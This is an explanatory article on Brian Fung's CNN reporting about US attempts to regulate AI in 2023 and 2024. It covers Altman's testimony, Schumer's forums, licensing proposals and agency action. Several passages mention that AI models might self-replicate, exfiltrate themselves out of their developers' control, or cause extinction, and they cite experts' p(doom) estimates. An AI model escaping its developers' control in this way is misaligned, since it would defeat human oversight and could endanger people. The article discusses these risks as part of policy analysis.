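# Brian Fung's CNN reporting on AI regulation, 2023 to 2024

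## Brian Fung's career and the policy beat

Brian Fung is an American journalist who covered technology, business and policy for CNN from May 2019 to the end of 2024. During his last two years there, the federal government made its first serious attempt to write rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the best-known example, in November 2022. Fung reported on the May 2023 Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation, on the closed sessions senators then held with outside experts, and on the bills that followed. Congress passed no broad AI law while he was at CNN.

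Fung wrote about phone companies, social networks and antitrust suits for years before covering AI, and those earlier fights served as comparisons for the one over AI regulation.

### Career

Fung was an associate editor at The Atlantic, where he oversaw the website's international and health sections, and then led technology coverage at National Journal, a Washington publication about politics and policy. He also helped launch the business site Quartz, according to *Brian Fung*, a short biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. In 2013 he moved to The Washington Post. A 2018 notice from Middlebury, his old college, listed his subjects at the Post as telecommunications, media, cryptocurrencies and competition.

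CNN hired Fung in April 2019, and he started in May. Talking Biz News (2019), a site about business journalism, reported that his work would appear on CNN Business, CNN Politics and television. So he was often writing the same story for people who follow companies and people who follow Congress.

In July 2024 CNN's chief executive, Mark Thompson, announced a restructuring that would cut roughly 100 of 3,500 jobs, according to Axios' *CNN boss lays out plans for digital future, layoffs to come* (2024). Fung was one of those laid off. "I'll stay a few months, then take time to rest and reflect," he wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted in *CNN tech reporter Fung among the layoffs* (Roush, 2024). He left at the end of the year. For the next nine months he ran an independent Twitch channel that mixed video games with conversation about technology and media. On September 10, 2025, *Tech reporter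 Fung joins Google* (Roush, 2025) reported that Fung had become an external communications manager at Google.

### Phone companies, platforms and antitrust

Much of Fung's work at the Post concerned the companies that carry internet traffic. The main dispute on that beat was over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider must treat all lawful traffic alike and may not block it, slow it or charge for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, wrote net neutrality rules in 2015. By late 2017, its new Republican majority was preparing to repeal them.

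When the industry was about to win federal deregulation, Fung reported that Comcast and Verizon had also asked the commission to make clear that its new policy would preempt, or override, state and local rules. The companies feared that states would fill the gap once the federal rules were gone, according to the summary of his story in Benton Foundation's *Brian Fung*.

Fung also spent much of his time on competition cases. When AT&T announced an $85.4 billion purchase of the media group Time Warner in 2016, he wrote about which agencies would review it. Benton Foundation's *Brian Fung* records that the Justice Department would probably ask whether the deal hurt competition, but the FCC, "a key player" in other recent megadeals, might have no part in the review. Jurisdiction often determines what a government can do about a new business.

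Fung covered the best-known of these cases at CNN. On December 9, 2020, the federal government and dozens of states sued Facebook, accusing it of abusing its dominance in social networking. CNN's *Facebook must be broken up, the US government says*, which Slav (2020) credited to Fung in *Federal government sues Facebook for monopoly*, explained that the government might force Facebook to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook had agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Its general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, objected that regulators had cleared both purchases at the time. Fung contrasted her objection with the view of William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that US merger law lets an agency revisit a deal it has cleared.

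In that story, Fung wrote in his own voice that Facebook had fine-tuned its message to say that it welcomed regulation, but that too hard a crackdown might give China a competitive edge. Both points came up again in the later debate over AI. He also warned that antitrust suits can take years. The suit against Facebook went to trial in April 2025, and in November 2025 a federal judge ruled for the company, by then renamed Meta.

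### How a technology bill becomes law, or doesn't

A bill starts in the House or the Senate and goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote on it, though most bills never get that vote. A bill that clears committee then needs a vote of the whole chamber, and the chamber's leaders decide whether and when to hold one. In the Senate a bare majority is usually not enough, because opponents can keep debate going (a filibuster) until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The other chamber must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill unfinished at the end lapses.

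Fung followed one bill through several of these steps in March 2024. The bill threatened the video app TikTok with a nationwide ban. Style Magazine's *Brian Fung*, a list of his reprinted CNN stories, includes his reports on the coming committee vote, the committee's unanimous approval and the full House vote. Congress then added a revised version of the bill to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed that April.

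Most technology bills of the period fared worse. In 2022, two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies failed despite support in both parties. The Los Angeles Times (2022) interviewed 45 lawmakers, aides, lobbyists and others, and attributed the failure to a huge lobbying campaign, partisan gridlock, personal animosity, bigger priorities, and inaction by Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate. Supporters' last hope was to attach their bills to the year-end spending bill, which Congress had to pass, but Axios' *Tech legislation's 2022 scorecard* (2022) reported that the text did not include them.

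Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had led the antitrust effort, counted more than 150 hearings on technology in that Congress. "We have done nothing in terms of setting standards when it comes to tech," she told colleagues in March 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported. She listed AI among the subjects on which Congress had produced nothing. Altman testified two months later.

### What a president and the agencies can do alone

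When Congress does not act, presidents often turn to executive orders, which are binding instructions to federal agencies. An order can tell agencies how to use powers and money they already have, but it cannot change a statute, and a later president can revoke it. President Trump signed one about social media on May 28, 2020. It declared that platforms which removed posts outside certain legal limits should lose part of their protection from lawsuits. Brookings pointed out a weakness in the order, which relied on a clause that courts rarely tested, while most cases were decided under a different one. President Biden revoked the order a year later.

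Two agencies recur in Fung's work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy and shares responsibility for policing competition with the Justice Department. It can pursue a company that lies about a new product without needing a new statute. For a first deception, it usually gets an order telling the company to stop, and the large fines come when a company breaks such an order. Facebook, for example, came to owe $5 billion in July 2019 because it had failed to honor a 2012 settlement that forbade deceptive claims about users' control of their data, as Platformer's *The FTC seeks to break up Facebook* recounts.

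The FCC's field is narrower, but within it the commission can write detailed rules, which a new majority can then repeal. On December 14, 2017, the FCC voted 3 to 2 along party lines to repeal its own net neutrality rules. Reuters' *Federal Communications Commission Repeals Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) called the repeal a victory for internet providers. Benton Foundation's *FCC Repeals 2015 Net Neutrality Protections* (2017) explains that the commission again classified broadband as an "information service", a category that carries much lighter duties than telephone service. A Democratic majority restored the rules in April 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. This precedent was relevant to anyone hoping for durable AI rules from an agency.

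### The platform liability shield

The law US politicians mention most often when they compare AI with social media is Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over their own decisions to take posts down. If a user libels someone on a social network, the injured person can sue the user, but the network can ask a judge to dismiss the claim against it early. Congress wanted young internet companies to be able to moderate content without risking ruin.

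Many lawmakers now think the protection went too far, though they disagree about why. Conservatives object that platforms can suppress right-wing views with impunity and want them to remove less, while Democrats want more removed and object that platforms escape responsibility for hate speech, election lies and false health information. This disagreement makes a joint bill hard to draft. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided on May 18, 2023, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether the protection covers YouTube's recommendations and left the lower courts' protections in place, as Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* explained to the law firm's clients.

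Despite regret over the law, members of both parties largely rejected outright repeal at a Senate hearing in March 2026 to mark its thirtieth year, and Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, found little sign of agreement on any smaller change. Daphne Keller of Stanford, a former Google lawyer, told the senators that repeal would not force platforms to remove offensive but lawful speech, since the First Amendment protects it, and that giant companies could survive the resulting lawsuits while smaller rivals could not. Another witness, the former congressman Brad Carson, has argued that the legal shield let technology companies "escape accountability" and warned Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI. Carson's account, in which Congress gave a young industry too much protection and then could not withdraw it, matters most for AI policy. Keller's objection is serious because it casts doubt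 on whether that protection was a mistake.

### Reading a news story for its framing

Framing is a reporter's choice of what to lead a news story with, whom to quote, what to compare the event with, and what to say in his or her own voice. Fung's early 2024 story, *Congress hasn’t been able to make social media safer. Here’s why*, shows how to examine these choices separately.

At a hearing on January 31, 2024, senators berated the heads of social media companies over harm to children. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called the companies' products "dangerous" (Fortune, 2024). In his lead on the hearing, Fung gave the companies' failures half a sentence and then shifted the blame to Congress, citing its "own glaring — and longstanding — inability" to legislate.

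He mostly quoted professional advocates. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a consumer group, had been chief of staff to Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, from 2017 to 2019. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology advocacy group, had been a policy director at Google. The story quotes no members of Congress or social media companies, so its account of why bills fail comes from people paid to push or stop them. These advocates know the subject well but have reasons to tell it in a certain way.

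Comparisons need the same care. In the story, the comparison of technology lobbying to "the same playbook that the tobacco companies used" is Weiss's, not Fung's. The remark that many lawmakers are vain and do not want colleagues to get the credit is easier to misattribute, because it reads like Fung's own verdict until the end of the sentence, where he attributes it to an unnamed child safety advocate.

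Fung is not always neutral when writing in his own voice. He wrote that for years "Republican stonewalling has made it almost impossible for Congress" to perform basic functions, and that the industry's wealth gave it "a distinct advantage", attributing neither claim to a source. He was more guarded about the platform liability shield. In 2023 he described it as a law that courts had "repeatedly said" gives broad protection, a line quoted in The Week's *The Supreme Court cases that could 'wreak havoc' on the internet*. In 2024 he again attributed the broad reading of the law to the courts, and he reported each party's complaint.

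The passage closest to the AI debate is about Microsoft, which had just endorsed a leading children's safety bill. Fung observed that the company had only a small stake in social media, through LinkedIn, so the bill would burden rivals such as Google far more. Kovacevich made the same point more bluntly. Having written that passage, Fung would probably also ask who gains when an AI company requests regulation, and readers can check his AI stories to see whether he did.

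### The surviving record

Many of Fung's CNN stories survive as reprints on local television stations' websites. Some reprints show a copyright year but no day, so the date has to come from events in the text. The social media story mentions "Wednesday's" hearing and a comment made on Thursday, which puts it no earlier than February 1, 2024. Headlines are poor evidence of a reporter's framing, because editors commonly write them and republishers change them. Style Magazine lists the same story as "Why Congress hasn't made social media safer." The reprint of the 2020 Facebook story has no byline. Author lists can also mislead. NDTV's *Brian Fung*, a list of Post stories that the Indian broadcaster republished, includes one under his name from October 30, 2019, five months after he moved to CNN.

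Fung's byline appeared on a CNN report almost four months after he left the network, which complicates the end date of his career there. On April 17, 2025, a federal judge ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in two markets for advertising technology. The Los Angeles Times' *The anti-trust tides have turned* (2025) confirms the date. CNN's report, *Google is an online advertising monopoly, judge rules*, carried the names of Fung and Clare Duffy and credited Lizzie Jury as a contributor. The most likely explanation is that Fung drafted background before he left, since newsrooms often do this for expected rulings and closing arguments took place in November 2024, while he was still on staff. The credits do not show who wrote which part. An earlier version, published by CTV News under the same title, lacks the Google statement and the outside experts that appear in the later one, so counting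 quotations from a single copy may be misleading.

The Google story appeared under Fung's name after 2024, but it doesn't cover AI policy. The fight in Congress over a federal moratorium on state AI laws and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan both date from 2025, after he had left CNN, and no known story under his byline covers either.

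## Altman's testimony and the Senate forums, 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to CNN (2023), Blumenthal said ChatGPT could just as easily have written an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of AI "hype".

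In *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (2023), Fung tried to explain why the day went so well for Altman. Senators who usually attacked technology executives had praised him. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, kept calling him "Sam". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, lost patience with a nuanced answer from Montgomery but cheered up when Altman listed his proposals point by point. Kennedy then asked whether Altman might run a new AI agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send some names.

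Fung's main explanation was that OpenAI had asked for regulation and had persuaded senators that it was serious. It also helped that OpenAI came to Congress "before the company or its technology had suffered any high-profile mishaps", whereas senators had spent years questioning social media executives about harm already done.

Fung's other explanation was that many lawmakers regretted the liability shield Congress had given online platforms in the 1990s. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he did not want to repeat that mistake. Altman made it easy for them to see AI as a fresh start. He told them that OpenAI did not depend on advertising, so it had no reason to get people to use its product as much as possible. In Fung's reading, Altman was offering lawmakers "a shot at redemption", and in return may have gained "a privileged position of influence" over the rules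 for his own industry.

About halfway through, Fung turned skeptical. He wrote that it "remains unclear" whether this time was different, since the big AI companies included Google and Meta, which Congress had criticized for years, and Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI. He thought Altman was drawing on "a familiar playbook for Silicon Valley": call the technology a neutral tool, admit to some faults and invite regulation. He had noted that Facebook had also welcomed regulation in 2020.

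Marcus warned the senators that a new AI agency could end in regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Fung added that the warning "could have applied just as easily to Congress itself". The night before the hearing, Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a private dinner. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the dinner, calling it "a magic show to the regulators".

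The story closes with Blumenthal's warning that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger" and shut out "responsible good guys", a group in which he included Altman. Fung quoted him without comment. The quotation is the best evidence in the piece because it shows that the senator in charge of the hearing understood how regulation can favor large companies but did not see OpenAI as one of them.

### What Altman asked for

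Fung's analysis never mentions Altman's main request, a licensing regime under which developers would need government permission to build or release certain AI models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with testing before release and publication of the results. Registration might only require developers to notify the government, so the written text left room for something much weaker than a license. His written recommendations also did not call for a new agency, but when he spoke he proposed one that could grant and revoke licenses.

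CNN's news report of the hearing explained the licensing idea, but readers of the analysis alone would have struggled to see what Marcus was worried about. A license can protect the companies that already have one, because they can afford the lawyers and testing and a start-up may not be able to. Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics researcher, told CNBC (2023) that smaller companies had this fear.

Marcus's position was also more complicated than it looks in the analysis. The Associated Press reported, in a story published by Cheddar, that IBM disagreed with "proposals by Altman and Marcus for an AI-focused regulator". So Marcus wanted an agency too, and his warning about regulatory capture makes more sense as advice on how to design one.

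### How other outlets covered the hearing

Nearly all the coverage noted Altman's warm welcome. Axios (2023) reported that senators were welcoming him as an entrepreneur, "at least for now", and listed "social media regrets" first among the day's themes. A report in the Deccan Herald contrasted the "friendly audience" with the scolding that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had received. The Washington Post's headline, which NextDraft's *CTRL Altman* reproduced, was "How OpenAI CEO Sam Altman won over Washington — for now", almost the same as CNN's.

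The suspicion was also common. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called the invitation to regulate "a smart maneuver", since a company that expects rules may as well help shape them. CNBC interviewed a group of critics. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which supports the Signal messaging app, compared the senators' praise to "celebrity worship". Meredith Broussard of New York University said that Facebook had used the same strategy for years, declaring itself ready for regulation and then lobbying for the opposite. Broussard's example supports Fung's claim about a playbook, which he did not support in his story.

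Fung's piece was more distinctive in its use of the social media comparison. Axios reported the senators' regret about social media as one of six themes, along with Altman's reply that "this is not social media" and needed a different response. Fung used that regret to explain how the senators behaved. His account of their motives is plausible, though he had only their public remarks as evidence.

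The Associated Press was more cautious than Fung, who wrote of rules that "may soon govern" Altman's products. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, saw "no immediate sign that Congress will craft sweeping new AI rules". That caution proved right, as the Senate effort ended in 2024 without a broad law. Fung worried that Altman would shape the rules, but his argument leaves out the possibility that a Congress that admired Altman and passed nothing could have suited OpenAI just as well.

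### The first AI Insight Forum

According to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He arranged nine closed sessions, which he called AI Insight Forums, where senators could hear from outside experts. He hosted them with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich.

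The first Senate forum took place on September 13, 2023. Fung reported in *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington* that more than 60 senators came. Besides the three men in the headline, the guests included the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, as well as union and civil rights leaders. Fung's opening sentence describes a three-hour hearing, but the Press Herald put the session at six hours, and it was not a hearing in the usual sense. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, the Associated Press's final report, that each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion.

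The main news of the day came from Schumer, who told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every hand went up. All the outlets relied on his account, and most added the same qualification, fairly summarized in the headline of Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). The question was so broad that a company hoping for voluntary standards and a company hoping for licenses could both say yes.

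Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, gave Fung a more useful account. She said the guests agreed on more federal research money, skilled immigration and education, which Fung described as traditional technology industry priorities. On whether AI needed a new federal agency, she said, "There was no discussion of that", though several people suggested a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body.

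Jalonick and O'Brien of the Associated Press reported the opposite, listing an independent agency among the ideas discussed and quoting Schumer, who called it "one of the biggest questions we have to answer". Cantwell may have missed part of the day, or may have meant that nobody debated the idea properly. Without a public transcript, readers could not tell which account was more accurate.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued that the law should regulate risky uses of AI and not just the algorithms. Under such a rule, a bank that used AI to judge loan applications would face stricter duties than a music app that used it to suggest songs. Much of the burden would fall on whoever deployed the system. A licensing rule applies to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it, so it mainly affects the few companies that build the most powerful models.

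Fung reported Krishna's preference but not that the industry was split over licensing. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) had reported earlier that day, in the Associated Press article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that Krishna opposed the licensing approach that other companies favored and Microsoft had endorsed.

### The closed doors

Schumer said that he kept the meeting confidential so that lawmakers could hear from outsiders in an "unvarnished way". This has some merit, because executives speaking on camera have shareholders and rivals listening. But much of what the guests said was still polished. CNN obtained Schumer's and Krishna's prepared remarks, and Musk and others talked to reporters outside. The public missed the discussion between the guests, which was the part most likely to be candid.

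Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that some groups had complained before the meeting about its format and the number of executives. Fung ended his story with senators who felt the same. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the meeting "a giant cocktail party" for the industry and asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to give it tips in private. He also accused Schumer of talking about technology constantly and doing nothing, citing the failed antitrust bills of 2022. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that senators had to listen without asking questions. She wanted "something real on the table" instead of general agreement about safety and innovation.

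The strongest criticism from outside Congress appears only in the Associated Press report. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Fung quoted civil rights leader Maya Wiley and Randi Weingarten, who heads a teachers' union, on what they wanted from the process, but neither attacked the guest list.

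### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, had recently published a rival legislative framework, an outline of a law that was not yet a bill. Fung described its three main parts as an independent body to oversee AI, a licensing regime for AI development, and a right for people to sue companies over harm caused by AI.

The oversight body would audit certain AI systems for harms before granting a license, according to Jalonick and O'Brien. Lawsuits would compensate people for harm the auditors missed, and the prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason to be careful even after they are licensed. Blumenthal compared the plan to the safety rules for aircraft, cars, drugs and medical devices. "This forum is not designed to produce legislation," he said. "Our subcommittee will produce legislation." He hoped to have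 a draft bill by the end of the year.

Fung presents the framework as the work of two critics of the technology industry and contrasts it with the executives' meeting down the hall. But four months earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley's own subcommittee had heard Altman ask for an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. Two of the framework's three parts closely match his request. Neither of Fung's stories mentions that request, so they don't show the resemblance, although it bears directly on Fung's suspicion in May that Altman might influence the rules.

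The senators may have drawn their plan from sources other than Altman. Marcus had asked for a regulator at the same hearing, and licensing is an old idea in other industries. OpenAI was also less receptive to the right to sue. Altman told Hawley in May that people could already sue the company under existing laws and that clearer laws would be good, but Axios doubted that he would ever accept full legal liability.

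### Extinction risk

Fung's May story covers the dangers of lost jobs, manipulated elections and threats to national security, but does not mention the possibility that AI could escape human control or kill large numbers of people. Altman had touched on loss of control when he proposed safeguards against models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape their developers' control. The Associated Press report on Cheddar included the remark and described it as a hint at "futuristic concerns".

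Fung opened his September forum story with the risk of extinction, quoting Musk, who told reporters there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all" and that he thought the chance was low. Fung introduced this as a summary of "the grave risks of AI". Further down he listed "civilizational risk", again from Musk, after discrimination and national security. He did not explain how AI might kill everyone or ask a scientist whether Musk was right.

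The story gives other harms more words but places them less prominently. Union leaders raise job losses in half a sentence, and jobs come up again in a list of things that generative AI might disrupt. Discrimination gets two brief mentions. Copyright gets more space, with lawsuits by authors and a paragraph on publishers, including CNN, that had blocked ChatGPT from using their work. Elections come near the end, in two sentences about a day-old bill to ban deceptive AI-made political ads. Fung was more up to date here than the Associated Press, which described legislation from the same senator, Amy Klobuchar, that would only have required disclaimers.

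Quoting Musk on the danger was not unusual. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) carried his statement that AI was "potentially harmful to all humans everywhere". The Associated Press handled the subject differently. Jalonick and O'Brien put existential risk in the middle of their report and noted that both Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had raised it. They later wrote that Musk's fears evoked "popular science fiction", then turned to Deborah Raji, who does not appear in Fung's story. Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, had tried to draw attention to harms already happening.

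The Associated Press made the danger sound like a film plot. Fung took it seriously enough to lead with it, but he attributed it only to Musk, which made it look like one famous businessman's opinion even though prominent AI researchers shared the concern.

Some of those researchers came to the eighth forum, on December 6, which Schumer devoted to "doomsday scenarios". Miller reports that he began by asking all seventeen guests for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from AI as capable as humans in every area. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies this risk, put his in double digits. Several others said zero. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, observed that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly" with a financial interest in AI. That pattern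 counts against the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that keep competitors out. According to Miller's sources, attendees quickly dismissed that theory.

### Altman returns in 2025

In May 2023, Fung had left open whether the AI industry would turn out differently from social media. A partial answer came on May 8, 2025, when Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, by then under Republican control. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be if the government had to approve AI systems in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to the transcript Lima-Strong published. A license to release a model is a form of advance approval, so Altman was rejecting his own proposal from 2023.

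Altman still supported some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He agreed with Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. But he told Schatz he had grown more afraid of rules going too far. He also did not think the government's standards body needed to set AI standards, although the other three witnesses did.

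The lesson senators drew from the internet also changed. In 2023, Durbin had called the early protection of online platforms a mistake. By 2025, Cruz was praising Washington's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as the model for AI, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which contained the liability shield. Altman had told senators in 2023 that AI was different from social media and needed a different response, but he now asked for "an approach like the internet". Axios (2025) reported a dramatic shift on Capitol Hill toward "scant, if any, regulation".

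The senators' manner had hardly changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described them as "largely friendly and deferential", even though Altman barely mentioned the safety concerns that had filled his first testimony. This counts against Fung's main explanation of the 2023 hearing, that Altman charmed Congress by asking for rules. If that were right, he should have had a harder time when he asked for fewer. The comparison is imperfect because the later hearing was about competition with China and took place before a different committee with a different majority. Still, both hearings fit a simpler explanation, that Altman told each committee roughly what its leaders already believed.

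OpenAI's position has shifted again since then. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that Altman had asked Congress to pay for more government testing of AI models and not to require approval before release. That September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, an idea close to the threshold in Altman's first testimony. CBS News' *OpenAI backks measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company also backed part of a House bill that would require independent audits. Fung's suspicion about the playbook is therefore best supported on licensing, Altman's most demanding request in 2023. On regulation in general, OpenAI's record is more mixed than Facebook's was in Broussard's account, since the company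 has gone back to asking for binding rules.

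## Stalled bills, agency action and state laws, 2023 to 2024

By February 2024 Schumer had finished his nine forums, but the broad AI bill he wanted did not exist. Fung reported in *AI could disrupt the election* that Congress was running out of time to pass one before the November vote. The surviving reprint does not show the day of publication, but the story mentions that Altman had called for a global AI regulator that week, and he did so in Dubai on February 13.

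The story opens with two deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for a real person. One was a robocall in a fake Biden voice, and the other was a fake hot-mic recording apparently meant to sink a Chicago mayoral campaign. Fung wrote that, according to policy experts and lawmakers, the country "urgently needs new laws" against such fakes, but that there were few signs Congress would pass any.

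The Washington Examiner's *Congress running low on time to address AI misinformation in elections* (2024) had made the same argument about the deadline three weeks earlier. Fung applied it to AI legislation in general, including bills on discrimination, copyright, job losses and national security. The argument is weaker for those subjects, because a law on job losses would be as useful in 2025 as in 2024. Paul Gallant, a policy analyst at the research firm Cowen, told Fung that Congress could try again the next year, but that waiting would leave the 2024 elections exposed.

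### Why the bills stalled

CNN counted more than 170 House and Senate bills from the previous year that mentioned AI. One would have banned deceptive deepfakes from elections, another would have kept AI from launching nuclear weapons, and a third would have let people sue over deepfakes of themselves. Others included ideas from the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, such as licenses for "high-risk" models and a new federal agency.

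The number of bills is a poor measure of progress, because any member can introduce one, and a bill that mentions AI once counts as much as one that would regulate the whole industry. Fung used the figure sensibly, as evidence that Congress had many ideas but "no clear plan" for getting any of them to the president.

Time was the most concrete obstacle. Gallant thought Congress might have as little as six months before its August recess, after which many members would be campaigning. Bills to fund the government would take up much of that time. Schumer had said he might fast-track a narrower bill on AI and elections, but a congressional aide told Fung this would get harder the longer he waited because "primaries are happening; no one's going to want to engage."

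A second aide, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, blamed the House, where the Republican majority was fighting internally and struggling to pass even basic funding bills. The aide also said too many members did not understand AI or take its threat to elections seriously. Schumer's forums could not have fixed that because he held them for senators.

Alan Davidson, a senior Commerce Department official, thought a national privacy law would break some of the deadlock. Such a law could settle what personal data companies may use to train AI models. Fung reported that many companies and consumer advocates saw it as "low-hanging fruit", but that the parties had failed to agree on one for years. A privacy law would also have done little about cloned voices on the phone, the problem Fung began with.

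### The unnamed sources

Much of the story's pessimism comes from three people Fung does not name, the two aides and a technology industry official. The official, who wanted to discuss private meetings with congressional offices, predicted that any bill that passed would be far less ambitious than the early announcements, and may also have hoped for that outcome. Fung does not give either aide's party. This matters most for the House committee aide, whose complaint about Republican infighting and a "preoccupation with culture war issues" would mean less from a Democrat than from a Republican.

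The forecast doesn't depend on the anonymous sources, though. Gallant said on the record that nothing looked likely to move, and anyone could check the calendar or see the disorder in the House, which had removed its speaker four months earlier. The anonymous sources matter more to the story's explanation of the delay, especially the claim that members knew too little about AI to act.

Those who were optimistic about AI legislation all spoke publicly. Schumer had said in a floor speech that both parties recognized "the need to get something done on AI", and his spokesperson promised a framework "in the near future". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, expected two Senate committees to try to advance some of the bills that year. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said House leaders of both parties wanted to pass five to ten bills. Marcus Molinaro, a New York Republican, said Speaker Mike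 Johnson wanted a bipartisan working group.

As one might expect, the named sources were hopeful and the unnamed ones doubtful. A member of Congress gains little by announcing that the leadership's project will fail, and an aide who did so could lose a job. Fung sided with the doubters, and at one point he went further than his evidence. After describing the forums, he wrote, "Then things fell silent." But the last forums were only in December, and a few lines later he reported that bipartisan talks had continued on key Senate committees since the holidays.

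### Biden's executive order

Fung closed by asking who would act if Congress didn't. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who had advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, told him that consumer protection agencies and financial regulators would have to use the laws they already had. She said many of them needed more money and that court challenges threatened their powers. State legislatures might then have to deal with the problem.

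President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. Fung gave it one sentence, saying it "further highlighted a contrast to Congress". No report by Fung on the order itself is known. CNN's main story, Saenz and Liptak's *White House tackles artificial intelligence with new executive order*, explained that developers of powerful systems would have to share safety test results with the government before release.

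The order based this reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above the models then on the market. It was much weaker than a licensing regime, because a company had to report its test results to the government but the order did not require it to wait for permission.

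CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* attributed the administration's reliance on executive powers to Congress's failure to agree, much as Fung did. CSIS also warned that the work would fall to understaffed agencies, which supports West's point about money.

### The Federal Trade Commission

West's description of agencies using old laws fits the FTC well. In April 2023 its chair, Lina Khan, warned that AI could "turbocharge" fraud. Three months later the agency opened an investigation of OpenAI. Hamilton (2023) reported in *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues* that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page letter with questions about its technology, customers, privacy safeguards and data security.

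The letter was a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company must answer, although the agency has not yet accused it of anything. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled data unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had harmed consumers, including their reputations. A chatbot could harm a real person's reputation by accusing them of a crime it made up. A finding against OpenAI under Section 5 of the FTC Act might lead to fines or a consent decree, which is a settlement with binding conditions.

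In January 2024 the FTC used a different power, Section 6(b) of the same act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies. Fung had raised a similar concern about Microsoft and OpenAI after Altman's Senate testimony.

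Fung's February story mentions neither action, though both would have helped readers judge West's prediction by showing the limits of existing law. The FTC could question OpenAI about false statements and study its investors, but it could not require tests before a model's release. It could also do little about election deepfakes. Schneier on Security's *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election* explains that the FTC polices truth in advertising but that political ads are largely exempt.

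### The robocall ruling

The omission of the FCC is harder to understand, since Fung had covered its robocall vote the week before. On February 8, 2024, the commission voted unanimously to outlaw unsolicited robocalls with AI-generated voices. *FCC votes to ban scam robocalls that use AI-generated voices* linked the vote to the fake Biden call, which had urged thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary.

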